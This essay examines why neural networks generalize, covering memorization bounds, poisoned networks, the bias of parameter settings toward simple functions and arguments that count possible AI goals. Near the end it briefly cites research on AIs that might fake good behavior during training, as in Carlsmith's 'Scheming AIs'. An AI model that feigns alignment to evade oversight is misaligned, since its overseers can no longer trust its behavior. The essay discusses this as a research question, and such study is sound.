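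Fitting random labels is different from fitting the true labels and then failing on new images. But Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, and the small Inception network fit those training sets perfectly too. If we randomize half of the labels, about 27,500 images end up with the right label, since a random class is correct one time in ten. If we regard those 27,500 images as the training set, the network fits it perfectly and gets the other 22,500 images wrong.

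*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the broader conclusion that even the functions that training can reach are not a simple class. If training reached only a simple subset of the functions a network can express, training error on random labels would be high, but it isn't.

### How many parameters memorization takes

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each. The construction works as follows:

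1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, so that no two inputs get the same one, and sort the inputs by that number.
2. Give each input its own ReLU neuron, with a bias that makes the neuron output 0 for all earlier inputs and a positive number for its own.
3. Choose the output weights in order. The first makes the first output correct. The second corrects the second output without affecting the first, because the second neuron is still 0 there, and so on.

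Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels with three color channels, so each image consists of 2,352 numbers. A network therefore needs at most 102,352 weights to memorize any labeling of 50,000 such images, about a sixteenth of the number of parameters in the small Inception network.

Far fewer parameters are enough if each can be very precise. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √N parameters can memorize N labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided the inputs are not too close together. Their network also turns each input into a single number. It divides the inputs into about √N groups and stores each group's inputs and labels in the digits of two huge whole numbers, much as Bartlett and colleagues store answers in the digits of a single weight. Later layers compare the current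 input with the stored ones and output the matching label.

This saves parameters but not bits, because each weight needs about √N bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that using B times fewer parameters always takes roughly B bits per parameter. A million yes-or-no labels could fit into about 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, again ignoring logarithmic factors, but at 16 bits per parameter they need at least 62,500 parameters.

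*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) extends the construction to networks of different shapes. With W neurons per layer and L layers, the number of labels a network can memorize grows roughly in proportion to W² × L², while its number of parameters grows in proportion to W² × L. Doubling the depth doubles the number of parameters but roughly quadruples the number of labels the network can memorize. This advantage disappears if some inputs are exponentially close together.

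Networks can also memorize with very coarse weights. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, studied threshold networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They proved that N such weights, plus lower-order terms, are enough to memorize any N yes-or-no labels. Networks with one-bit weights can't do this with far fewer than N weights, because N arbitrary labels contain N bits.

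Memorizing only the exceptions to a rule takes fewer weights than memorizing every label. Suppose a small network computes a rule that correctly labels 99% of a million examples. To fit the rest, Harel and colleagues add a second network that outputs 1 on exactly the exceptions, and combine the two outputs with XOR. Specifying which 10,000 of the million examples are exceptions takes about 81,000 bits, so the second network needs about 81,000 weights, plus smaller terms.

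### Poisoned networks

Memorization bounds concern a network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2019), Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland looked for networks that fit the training data but systematically fail on new data. The group trained networks to be right on the training set and wrong on a separate "poison" set of examples from the same source, then tested the networks on a third set not used in training.

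On a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in spirals, ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues started from points along that training run and repeatedly found poisoned networks nearby. These had near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

They repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on photographs of house numbers. The ordinary network and the poisoned one had the same architecture and initial weights, and both got every training image right. On test images, the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. Belrose and Pope cite this work as evidence that networks can express functions that generalize badly, and describe the poisoned networks as no better than chance. That is accurate for the toy problem. On the house numbers, where there are ten possible digits,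 28.2% is well above chance, though still very poor for a network with perfect training accuracy.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained poisoned networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They also looked for expressible functions that are better than the ones training finds. A network trained on all of MNIST fits any 600 of its images and recognizes new digits much better than a network trained on only those 600, but training on the 600 images never produced a network that good. The size limit excludes neither the poisoned functions nor these better ones, so it cannot explain why training finds functions that generalize better than the poisoned ones but worse than the better ones.

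One proposed explanation is that bad functions take up much less of the space of parameter settings than good ones. In *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022), most randomly sampled settings that fit a small training set also did well on test images.

### How much of generalization the limit explains

A size limit can guarantee generalization if there are enough training examples. Suppose a network can express M functions, and we draw N examples independently from some source. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs from that source fits all N examples with probability (1 − ε)^N. The probability that at least one function with an error of ε or more fits them all is therefore at most

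M × (1 − ε)^N.

If this bound is tiny, we can expect any function that fits the examples to do well on new inputs from the same source, even if the training method isn't biased toward functions that generalize well. A threshold neuron with 20 inputs can express fewer than 2^400 functions. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.03, the bound is below 2^(−39), so a neuron that fits all the examples is almost certainly right on more than 97% of new inputs.

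The bound gives no useful guarantee for the small Inception network. The network's 1.65 million parameters contain about 53 million bits at 32 bits each, while the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes contain only about 166,000. The training set would need about 16 million images for the bound to guarantee that a network with perfect training accuracy does better than random guessing. A more careful count of the functions might lower that number, but the random-label results suggest that it could not bring it close to 50,000. Since the network can fit almost any labels on its training set, the limit explains almost none of its 85.75% accuracy on new images.

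Huang and colleagues also compared a ResNet-18 with 269,722 parameters to a linear model with 298,369 on CIFAR-10. The linear model computes weighted sums of pixel values and of products of two pixel values. Both models fit all the training images, but the ResNet got 92% of test images right and the linear model only 49%. Because the models are similar in size, the number of parameters can't explain this difference.

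The limit explains more if the network is as small as the data allow. Harel and colleagues proved this for threshold networks with one-bit weights and a fixed number of layers. If 10% of the training labels are randomly wrong and the training set is large enough, the smallest network that fits every training label is wrong on only about 10% of new inputs. However, developers usually train networks far larger than the smallest one that would fit.

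The limit also matters more if the training set is very large. Suppose a network with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits trains on 2 × 10^13 words from a vocabulary of 65,536. If the words were random, recording them would take 3.2 × 10^14 bits, 20 times what the parameters can hold, so the network could memorize only about a twentieth of them. If it predicts real text much better than memorizing that fraction would allow, it must be using regularities in the text.

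Even then, the guarantee covers only typical inputs from the same source as the training data. A function can be right on nearly all of those inputs and still be wrong on rare or unfamiliar ones, and such errors often take few extra parameters to express. In the addition example, if the 992 training problems are random, about 370 of the 1,000 possible combinations for the first three digits never occur. One more neuron, with 82 parameters, can make a network add 1 to the answer whenever a problem starts with one particular missing combination. The network then gets 100,000 problems wrong and still fits the whole training set. To exclude this function but still allow correct addition, a size limit would have to leave the network almost no parameters beyond the ones it needs to add.

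## How parameter settings are spread over the expressible functions

A network can usually express many functions that fit its training set and fail on new inputs, but training rarely produces one of them. Part of the reason is that some functions correspond to vastly more parameter settings than others, a difference that counting functions doesn't measure.

We therefore have to distinguish the functions that at least one parameter setting computes, those that random settings are likely to compute, and those that training reaches. The first two can differ greatly even for a single neuron.

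### Many settings, one function

Take a threshold neuron with two input bits. Let each weight be −1, 0 or 1, and let the bias be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 settings, which together give all 14 threshold functions of two inputs:

| Function | Settings that compute it | Share of settings |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 | 33% |
| always 1 | 12 | 33% |
| each of the other 12 threshold functions | 1 | 3% |
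| XOR, XNOR | 0 | 0% |

With a bias of −1.5, for example, the total is above zero only if both weights and both inputs are 1. One pair of weights therefore gives AND, and the other eight pairs give "always 0".

The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes with that setting. Here it takes 36 settings to 14 functions. If we draw a setting at random, each function's probability is its share of the settings.

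Now suppose we know that the output is 0 on inputs 00 and 01. The four Boolean functions that fit are "always 0", AND, "x", and "x AND NOT y". The neuron can express all four, so its size limit excludes none of them. If we draw random settings until one fits, we get "always 0" with a probability of 12 in 15, whereas each function would have a probability of one in four if we counted them equally.

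Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a similar result for a neuron with any number n of inputs. Their neuron has no bias and outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input patterns on which the neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

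For two inputs this is easy to check. Suppose the weight on x is the larger one, ignoring signs:

| Weight on x | Weight on y | Inputs with output 1 | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| positive | negative | 10, 11 | 2 |
| negative | positive | 01 | 1 |
| negative | negative | none | 0 |

The four combinations of signs are equally likely and each gives a different total, so the four totals are equally likely too. The proof shows that for n inputs, each of the 2^n combinations of signs also gives a different total.

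With seven inputs, such a neuron computes "always 0" with probability 1/128. If we filled in the truth table by tossing coins, that probability would be 2^(−128). The neuron can compute only seven of the 128 functions with exactly one 1 in their truth table, and these seven have a combined probability of 1/128. Each number of 1s near the middle of the range also has probability 1/128, but it is divided among far more functions. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, at least for infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference for truth tables that are mostly 0s or mostly 1s.

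### The seven-input experiments

We can list every setting of a single neuron with coarse weights. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports such a list for a neuron with seven inputs and three bits per parameter, which has 2^24, or about 17 million, settings. Larger networks have far too many settings to list, so researchers sample them.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output bit. Its 2,001 parameters, at 32 bits each, hold about 64,000 bits, while a truth table for seven inputs has only 128. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. Its size therefore excludes almost none of them, and any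 preference for some functions over others has to come from how parameter settings map to functions.

They drew random parameters up to ten billion times and recorded the truth table each time. Some functions came up many times, whereas ten billion truth tables made by tossing coins would almost certainly all be different. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore comes up about once in 89 draws, and the thousandth most common about once in 89,000.

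If this pattern continues down to the least likely functions, the most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude, and about half of the total probability belongs to one in every 2^64 functions. Ten billion samples can only show the first ten orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation.

In a sample of 100 million settings, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure uses the idea behind common file compression. It cuts the truth table into words from left to right, ending each word as soon as it forms a string that has not appeared earlier, so a repetitive table has few words. For 128 bits, the complexity is 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the table forwards and backwards. The table 0101…01 has three words (0, 1 and the rest), so its complexity is 21. The two constant tables get 7 by definition.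 The size of the shortest Boolean formula and several other measures gave similar results.

There is a general reason why likely functions have to be simple. Suppose random settings give some function with a probability of one in a million. At most a million functions can be that likely, so we can pick ours out of a list of them with a number of about 20 bits. A short program can produce the list by running through all the settings of the network. The function therefore has a short program too, and the same reasoning gives the bound

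P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b depend on the network. The universal prior falls off with program length in the same exponential way. But the argument only shows that complex functions cannot be likely. A map that spread its settings evenly over all functions would satisfy it as well, so it took the experiments to show that this map is so uneven.

With ReLU neurons, it was hard to test whether the preference for simple functions causes good generalization, because changing the distribution of the random parameters barely changes the preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this by using ten layers of 40 neurons with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function. As the typical size of the random weights increases, such a network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences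 between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

They measured the preference with 100 million random settings. They then trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, starting from small or large random weights, and tested it on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit such a training set, and choosing one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. The network that started from small weights did much better than guessing when the target function was simple. The one that started from weights eight times as large did significantly worse, although it had the same architecture and could express the same functions. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

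The difference depends on how steeply probability falls with complexity. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. For small weights, the probability of a single function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If probability fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 would together be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Probability also falls too slowly in the network with large weights. It produces mostly complex functions, even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability.

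I give more weight to this experiment than to the earlier correlations because it changes the map from parameters to functions without changing which functions the network can express. Larger initial weights also led to more errors in wider networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### Why random settings can generalize

Imagine training a network by guess and check: draw random settings until one fits all the training examples. Let p be the probability that a random setting computes the intended function. By the same reasoning that gave the bound M × (1 − ε)^N in the previous section, the expected share with an error of ε or more, among the settings that fit N random examples, is at most

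(1 − ε)^N / p.

Here 1/p replaces M, the number of expressible functions. If many parameter settings produce the intended function, 1/p can be far smaller than M.

Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that this happens when a much smaller network can compute the intended function. Suppose a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 10 neurons computes it, and we train a larger network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons. We can place the small network inside the large one by fixing the output weights and the weights that feed ten chosen neurons in each layer. That fixes about 100,000 parameters and leaves nearly ten million free. If each parameter has 16 bits, p is at least about 2^(−1,600,000). About 22 million examples then make an error above 5% unlikely, while a bound based on the count of all functions would require more than two billion.

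This argument needs weights with a limited number of values, because a real-valued weight has probability zero of equaling any exact number. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends it to ReLU networks with real-valued weights by showing that the function barely changes when every weight of the small network varies slightly. If the small network has width w and depth d and the large one has width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most about w × d × W × D / n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here w and d can be those of the smallest network that explains the data, even if its size is unknown. If that network is nearly as big as the large one, the bound offers little advantage.

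Random settings can also generalize when some training labels are wrong. Harel and colleagues proved that, with one-bit weights, a random network that fits a noisy training set generalizes nearly as well as the smallest network that fits it. Madhow and Wang obtained a similar result for real-valued weights, even if an adversary chooses which labels to change.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that an image classifier with random parameters fits the training labels, and derived error bounds from it. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, while the true errors were 2.3% and 32%. The bounds are loose, but both are below the 50% error of random guessing, which a bound based on the number of expressible functions could not achieve. They depend on the assumption that training picks almost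 at random among the parameter settings that fit the labels.

### What gradient descent adds

People usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by guess and check. SGD adjusts the parameters step by step, using a small batch of examples each time.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starts and counted how often it arrived at each function, meaning each way of labeling the test set. They also estimated how often random settings that fit the training set would give the same labels. The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and several variants of SGD. Functions that fit the training set differed in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found one of the tiny group with the highest probabilities.

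They concluded that the map is the main source of the preference for simple functions, and that the optimizer makes smaller corrections. But they calculated the random-sampling probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they could observe only the functions that training produced often enough to appear in their sample.

Direct tests have given conflicting answers. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check generalizes about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein disputed this in 2024. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues reported confounding factors in the earlier experiments, and in their own tests guess and check did worse, especially for wide networks. These tests used at most 32 training examples in two classes, because the number of guesses soon becomes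 unmanageable.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got to 600 examples in ten classes without guessing. They used a method from statistical physics, a random walk through the parameter settings that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly it has to steer reveals how many settings have each combination. The networks had weights of −1 or 1, and some runs took more than 600 hours. For the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, typical settings that fit the training set compare with gradient descent as follows:

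| Dataset | Training images | Test accuracy, random settings | Test accuracy, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. The advantage does shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of errors doesn't always. On MNIST, random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

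Yang and colleagues (2026) found that with larger training sets, typical settings often matched or beat carefully tuned SGD, though in one example this no longer held for wide networks. So the disagreement depends partly on how much data the network gets, and perhaps also on its shape.

Alexander and colleagues proved that a network's shape can greatly affect how well guess and check works, in a simplified model where the network is a product of matrices. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements of it. As the matrices get wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a random setting chosen without looking at the data. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, so fitting some measurements gives no information about the others. As the product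 gets longer, guess and check approaches perfect reconstruction. Gradient descent does well in both cases. The result proves that for some networks the optimizer adds a preference that is missing from the map from parameters to functions.

The map from parameters to functions seems to account for much of why small networks generalize at all, and gradient descent often improves generalization considerably further. It is less clear how much each contributes in large language models, since none of these experiments came near that scale. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in such models comes from preferences that the optimizer adds.

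### The preference depends on the architecture

Neural networks do not have to favor simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined networks with random weights and traced the preference for simple functions to the architecture. They reproduced Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check results after replacing the measure of error used in training, but the results disappeared when they used an architecture designed not to have this preference.

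Simplicity also depends on the complexity measure and the network. A function with a short program can compress poorly under Lempel-Ziv, and a function that is easy for one architecture may be hard for another. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure of complexity best captures the regularities of real data.

### Expressible but hard to reach

Some functions have small networks that training hardly ever finds. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd. The XOR network from the first section extends to any number of inputs. If s is the number of 1s, the output is

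max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1) + 2 × max(0, s − 2) − …,

with one ReLU neuron for each input bit. For 20 inputs this takes 441 parameters.

Suppose the target is the parity of a secret subset of the 100 input bits. Specifying the subset takes only 100 bits. Slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine it, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations. Finding it by gradient descent is much harder, because a nearly correct subset predicts the target no better than a constant does. A network that computes the parity of all the selected bits except one is wrong whenever the missing bit is 1, which is exactly half of the inputs.

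The same problem affects the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. For the squared error over all inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret, averaged over the 2^100 possible selections, is typically about 10^(−15) times as large as the gradient of the network's output on a single input. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are almost one part in ten million, far larger than this part of the gradient, and hide it. Parities of two or three bits are much easier to learn because there are far fewer candidates.

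Even with seven inputs, training may not find a function that the network can express. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments, plain SGD often failed to fit the training set, even after many thousands of steps, although their network can express almost every function. They switched to a variant that shows the network more of the examples it gets wrong, and this variant succeeded in almost all cases. Which functions training reaches therefore depends on the training method as well as the network.

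*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, 2024) explains why transformers have particular trouble with parity. A function is sensitive if changing a single input bit often changes the output. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any bit flips it. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. In an input of 1,000 bits, one bit may shift an average by only a thousandth, so the network has to amplify tiny differences to respond to every bit.

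Hahn and Rofin proved that transformer settings that compute highly sensitive functions, such as parity, on long inputs are isolated in parameter space, so after a small change to the weights the transformer no longer computes the function. Training therefore tends toward less sensitive functions, and transformers that learn parity on short inputs often fail on longer ones. A setting that gets the longer inputs right may well exist, but neither random sampling nor gradient descent is likely to find it because it is so isolated.

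## What counts as a goal, and how many goals fit in a network

The counts so far concern functions from inputs to outputs. To apply them to goals, we have to decide what a goal is. A goal could be a verdict on every possible state of the world, a pattern in a system's behavior, or a stored reference to concepts the system already has. The network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is far too few for almost all arbitrary sets of verdicts but plenty for a reference.

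### A verdict on every state of the world

Suppose we describe the state of the world with 50 bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether the door is locked. A goal sorts the 2^50 possible states into good and bad ones, so it is a Boolean function of 50 inputs. Its truth table has about 1.1 × 10^15 entries and takes up 141 terabytes. The network's parameters take up two terabytes, so the network can sort all the states correctly for fewer than one in 2^(10^15) of these goals.

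Finer goals need even more bits. Ranking all 2^50 states from best to worst takes about 5.5 × 10^16 bits, almost 50 times as many. And 50 bits is a very crude description of the world, since a chessboard alone takes 237 bits to describe if each of its 64 squares can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece.

Nearly all of these goals are very strange. In a typical table, about half of the states are good, and whether unlocking the door makes things better or worse depends on the other 49 answers in no discernible pattern. Achieving such a goal would usually take little effort, because 50 states differ from the current one in a single answer and about 25 of them are good, but it would be hard to know which ones.

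"Checkmate the opponent" is also a verdict on states, in this case chess positions, but a short program can compute it.

### A pattern of behavior

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defines goals informally, in terms of behavior. A system has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

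Different verdict tables can lead to the same behavior. Suppose a robot can only switch a lamp on or off, in a room with a door and a window that can each be open or shut. The room has eight possible states, so there are 256 verdict tables. For each position of the door and window, the robot compares the state with the lamp on to the state with the lamp off. If only one is good, it sets the lamp accordingly, and otherwise it leaves the lamp alone. That makes three possible behaviors for each of four positions, or 3^4 = 81 patterns of behavior. The table in which every state is good and the table in which every state is bad both make the robot always leave the lamp alone, as do 14 others.

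Many more verdict tables produce the same behavior if the system can distinguish only a few situations. Suppose it can tell 1,000 situations apart and has four possible actions. A policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each situation, then takes 2,000 bits to specify, so there are 2^2,000 policies. The verdict tables can't produce more policies than that, however many tables we consider.

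Most policies have no goal in Armstrong's sense. Suppose each action always leads to its own outcome, and a policy is goal-directed if it produces the same outcome in at least 900 of the 1,000 situations. About 2^625 policies qualify, or one in 2^1,375. If we identify each goal by its outcome, these policies have only four distinct goals.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about systems that change over time. They write that systems that optimize a fixed objective are "measure zero" among all such systems, so one drawn at random would almost surely not be an optimizer of this kind. They conclude that developers should not expect AIs to act as optimizers without considerable effort. However, functions that add four-digit numbers correctly are also extremely rare, and networks still learn addition, so the rarity of optimizers is weak evidence about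 what training produces.

### A reference to concepts the network already has

A network trained on text develops internal representations of many concepts, and a goal could refer to some of them. There are about 1.7 × 10^17 ways to choose three concepts from a million, so specifying one such choice takes about 57 bits, which fit in four 16-bit parameters. A more detailed goal could give each of 10,000 features an 8-bit weight for how much it matters. That takes 80,000 bits, or 5,000 parameters, and allows 2^80,000 settings. Some settings express the same preferences, as when one doubles every weight in the other, but excluding these duplicates removes only a few of the 80,000 bits.

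Joe Carlsmith makes a similar estimate in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior during training. Even if a network had 2^50 concepts, an efficient code would need at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith also imagines a database that stores simpler concepts first, with "pleasure" at position 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at position 125,355. Writing these positions in binary takes 4 and 17 bits, so referring to the more complex concept takes only 13 more bits. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, since real networks may not store or look up concepts this way.

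A reference can also pick out something the network cannot compute. One example is probably "reach a position from which White wins with perfect play" on a very large chessboard. The network could still pursue this goal using rough estimates. Armstrong's example is an intelligence that tries to disprove a basic rule of classical logic within classical logic. No state of the world would count as success, so the goal's verdict table contains only 0s, as does the table for any other impossible goal.

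A chatbot's parameters do not have to contain its goal, because the prompt can supply it. A vocabulary of 65,536 words allows 2^16,000 different 1,000-word prompts. Even if only a tiny share are sensible instructions, a network with fixed parameters could pursue an enormous number of goals. It still computes only one function, because the instruction is part of the input.

| What a goal is | Bits per goal | Share that fits in 1.6 × 10^13 bits |
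|---|---|---|
| A good-or-bad verdict on each of 2^50 states | 1.1 × 10^15 | less than one in 2^(10^15) |
| One of four actions in each of 1,000 situations | 2,000 | all |
| Three of a million known concepts | 57 | all |
| 8-bit weights on 10,000 known features | 80,000 | all |

With more than 8 trillion situations, the policies would no longer all fit either. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states the goal-counting argument in terms of a "vast space of possible goals." Every row of the table describes a vast space, but the size limit excludes goals only in the first row.

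### Yudkowsky's trillion bits

In a well-known passage from a 2008 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky limited his discussion of possible minds to those "whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or less." There are then 2^(10^12) chances to falsify a claim that every such mind has some property, and as many to confirm a claim that at least one does. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes and criticizes this passage and a later version that uses only a million bits.

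A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth of what the trillion-parameter network holds. That is too little to hold most verdict tables for 40-bit states, but a goal of 80,000 bits would take up less than a ten-millionth of that space. Yudkowsky counts descriptions of limited length, not truth tables, so the fact that most Boolean functions are too complex for any feasible network is no objection to the passage.

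The number of minds may be much smaller than 2^(10^12), because several descriptions can specify the same mind and, as Gyges points out, most descriptions drawn at random don't specify a mind.

A huge number of chances to be true does not make a claim likely. No trillion-bit description generates a typical string of two trillion bits, because there are far fewer such descriptions than strings. The claim that some trillion-bit mind can recite this string from memory therefore has 2^(10^12) chances to be true, but it is false. This does not affect Yudkowsky's main advice to distrust generalizations about all possible minds.

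Gyges accepts that the passage may only be about what is possible, but argues that Yudkowsky elsewhere uses the size of the space to predict what AI will want. A mind can exist somewhere in such a space without anyone being able to find it. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström (2015) discusses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt about a library of all programs up to 10^20 characters long. Husfeldt and Häggström both accept that the library contains a superintelligent program. Husfeldt argued that exhaustive search could never find it and doubted that machine learning would. Häggström replied that the library has structure, since otherwise nobody could write useful programs, and that evolution found the human brain through a long series of small steps.

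### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Nick Bostrom, 2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal." Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island.

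The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because it would need a lot of memory to hold them and processing power to connect them to its decisions. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary, mentions the same limit but adds that it should not distract from the larger point.

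That is reasonable if goals are references. If they are arbitrary verdict tables, the exception covers almost every goal, even for the most intelligent systems.

Armstrong is more explicit and calls the thesis false if "taken literally." He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less capable, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent. For example, a goal might take five planets' worth of material to describe, or the agent might need twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. The restricted thesis covers only goals "of feasible complexity."

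Five planets the size of Earth could store about 6.6 × 10^50 bits at one bit per atom. A verdict table needs more bits than that once each state takes 169 bits to describe, about as many as 21 letters of text. Armstrong's thesis therefore leaves out nearly all verdict tables for a world described in any detail.

The twenty-year check is a different obstacle, because a goal can be short to describe but take very long to evaluate. An example is a goal defined by the first function that needs more than some huge number of gates.

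Within these limits, the thesis is hard to deny. Armstrong points out that if no efficient system could have a particular goal, then a highly motivated human society could not build an efficient system with that goal, even in a million years. Shannon's count gives no reason to think this is true of a goal we can state in a sentence and check quickly. But we learn little from the thesis about how to give an AI the goal we want. Bostrom notes that this could be hard even for people who know how to build an intelligent system.

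The thesis is trivially true for a program that searches for plans and scores them with a separate formula, because we can replace the formula and leave the rest unchanged. Armstrong notes that many possible designs, including neural networks, are not built this way.

### Whether networks have a separate goal component

Belrose and Pope use the term goal realism for the view that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behavior and explain it. In the clearest version, the AI has a "goal slot" and a general "goal-achieving engine", so changing the goal in the slot redirects the engine. They defend the opposing view, goal reductionism, which holds that training produces many habits that different contexts trigger, and that a goal is only a compact way for people to describe the resulting behavior.

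One argument is that a goal slot takes up a lot of a network's capacity, because an engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal.

This argument gets weaker as the system has to serve more goals. For a single goal, storing one of four actions for each of a million situations takes 2 million bits. If a general planner takes 10 million bits, storing the actions takes less space. But for 1,000 unrelated goals, the stored actions take 2 billion bits, while the planner needs only 10 more bits to specify the goal. The argument is therefore stronger for a network with one narrow task than for a chatbot that has to follow many kinds of instructions.

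Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to behavior. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the program to find ones that exploit errors in the scoring, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They do not expect it to start blackmailing the management. The example shows that the outcome depends on the language model as well as the score. But the plan to never operate would also be fairly effective at preventing lawsuits over operations, so the inner objective is not as irrelevant as they suggest.

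A third argument starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots, given that both aims would have fed its ancestors equally well. Belrose and Pope answer that goals have no such precise content. In their view, if two goals would lead to the same behavior in every possible situation, the difference between them has no practical consequences.

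This is a sensible standard, but "any possible situation" includes many that never came up in training. For example, it matters whether the frog eats black pellets that someone throws at it. A reductionist about AI still has to consider all the ways a network might behave on unfamiliar inputs.

The best case for realism is that goals predict behavior in new situations. Suppose a chess program has always promoted its pawns to queens, and then reaches a rare position where only promoting to a knight wins. If we think of the program as trying to win, we expect it to choose the knight, which we wouldn't expect from its past habits alone. "Play the winning move" is also a much shorter rule than a list of moves, so the preference for simple functions might favor a general procedure for pursuing goals. And a network trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, just as organisms have specialized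 organs even though evolution selects whole organisms.

Behavior alone can't settle this dispute, so some researchers look inside the network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model with prompts that listed two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier text) whose output represented the next task before the model began writing code for it. When they copied this output from the model's run on a Python program into its run on a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases.

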